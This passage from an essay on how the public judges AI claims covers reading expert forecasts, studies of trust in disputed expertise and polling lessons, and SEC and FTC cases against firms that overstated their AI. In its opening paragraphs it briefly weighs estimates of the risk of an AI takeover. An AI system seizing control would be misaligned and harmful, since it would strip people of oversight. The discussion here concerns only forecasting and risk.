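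Pupils can also learn to read the forecasts properly. A middle estimate of 2040 means that Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before that year as after it, not that he predicts it will happen in 2040. A 20% chance is also far from zero, since most people would not board a plane with that chance of crashing.

Careful reading may also show that two experts disagree less than they seem to. Christiano was talking about a takeover and Erdil about AI's abilities, and Christiano did not put a number on his "high risk". Someone who accepted Erdil's 20% and thought half of those cases would end in a takeover would put the risk of a takeover by this route at 10%, which many people would call high. The two men may still disagree, but a pupil who compared only the headlines would not think to check whether they do.

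Some evidence suggests that education helps people follow disputes among experts. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which Australians read short news articles where one scientist made a claim and another person disputed it. The articles varied in whether the critic was an expert in the subject and whether the critic had something to gain. In all three experiments, people trusted the original scientist more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. Among the 105 students in the first, those with higher science literacy paid more attention to both expertise and vested interests. In the other two, with 110 and 105 people, the effects of literacy were mixed, and participants mostly ignored vested interests.

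The articles covered neutral subjects, such as whether a species of bird flies higher on moonlit nights. People may be less careful when they have already taken a side. In *Why do scientists disagree?* (2019), education was not significantly related to how people explained scientific disputes, but conservatives were more likely than liberals to blame disputes about climate change on the scientists' interests or values.

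Lessons about a method may be less affected by which side people are on. *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by “Survey Methods 101”* (2026) tested short lessons on how opinion polls work. Among people who had a lesson, the better educated rated low-quality polls lower than the less educated did, but the two groups rated high-quality polls about the same. The effect did not depend on whether a poll's results suited people's existing views. A similar lesson on AI forecasts might cover what the forecaster predicts, by when, and how earlier predictions turned out. Pupils would still be unsure about an AI takeover, as the experts are, but they would be better able to recognise new evidence.

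### Stopping false claims at their source

Education leaves people to judge each claim for themselves. Regulators can instead act against companies that make false claims, which protects even people who have never taken a course.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, but according to the SEC it had no such capability. The two firms paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

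The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the service's limitations, and stop claiming that the service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

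A lesson on how LLMs work would not have exposed either claim. Delphia's clients could not see how it chose investments, and someone who needs a lawyer usually can't tell whether a legal document is sound. But the SEC could demand Delphia's records, and the FTC could ask the legal service for its test results. Unlike general warnings about AI, enforcement removes a particular false claim without making people more suspicious of accurate ones.

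But regulators are slow. Delphia began making its claims in 2019, more than four years before the settlement. The penalties were also small, so a larger company might treat them as a cost of advertising. And since the agencies investigate only some companies, customers cannot assume that an unchallenged claim is true.

Regulators can do much less about forecasts. Whether Delphia's software existed was a question of fact. But a prediction that AI will replace most lawyers within ten years may be sincere, and nobody can prove it false today. American law also gives companies some protection when they make predictions to investors with suitable warnings. The agencies mostly cannot act against journalists, novelists and social media users who exaggerate what AI can do, because these people are not selling the product. Companies can also mislead people with true statements, for example by advertising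 a high test score that has little to do with the customer's task.

Consumer and investor protection law covers almost no dismissals of AI, since it deals with people who lose money because a seller promised too much. Someone who ignores good advice from a chatbot, after hearing that it can only repeat its training data, has usually bought nothing and has no company to complain about.
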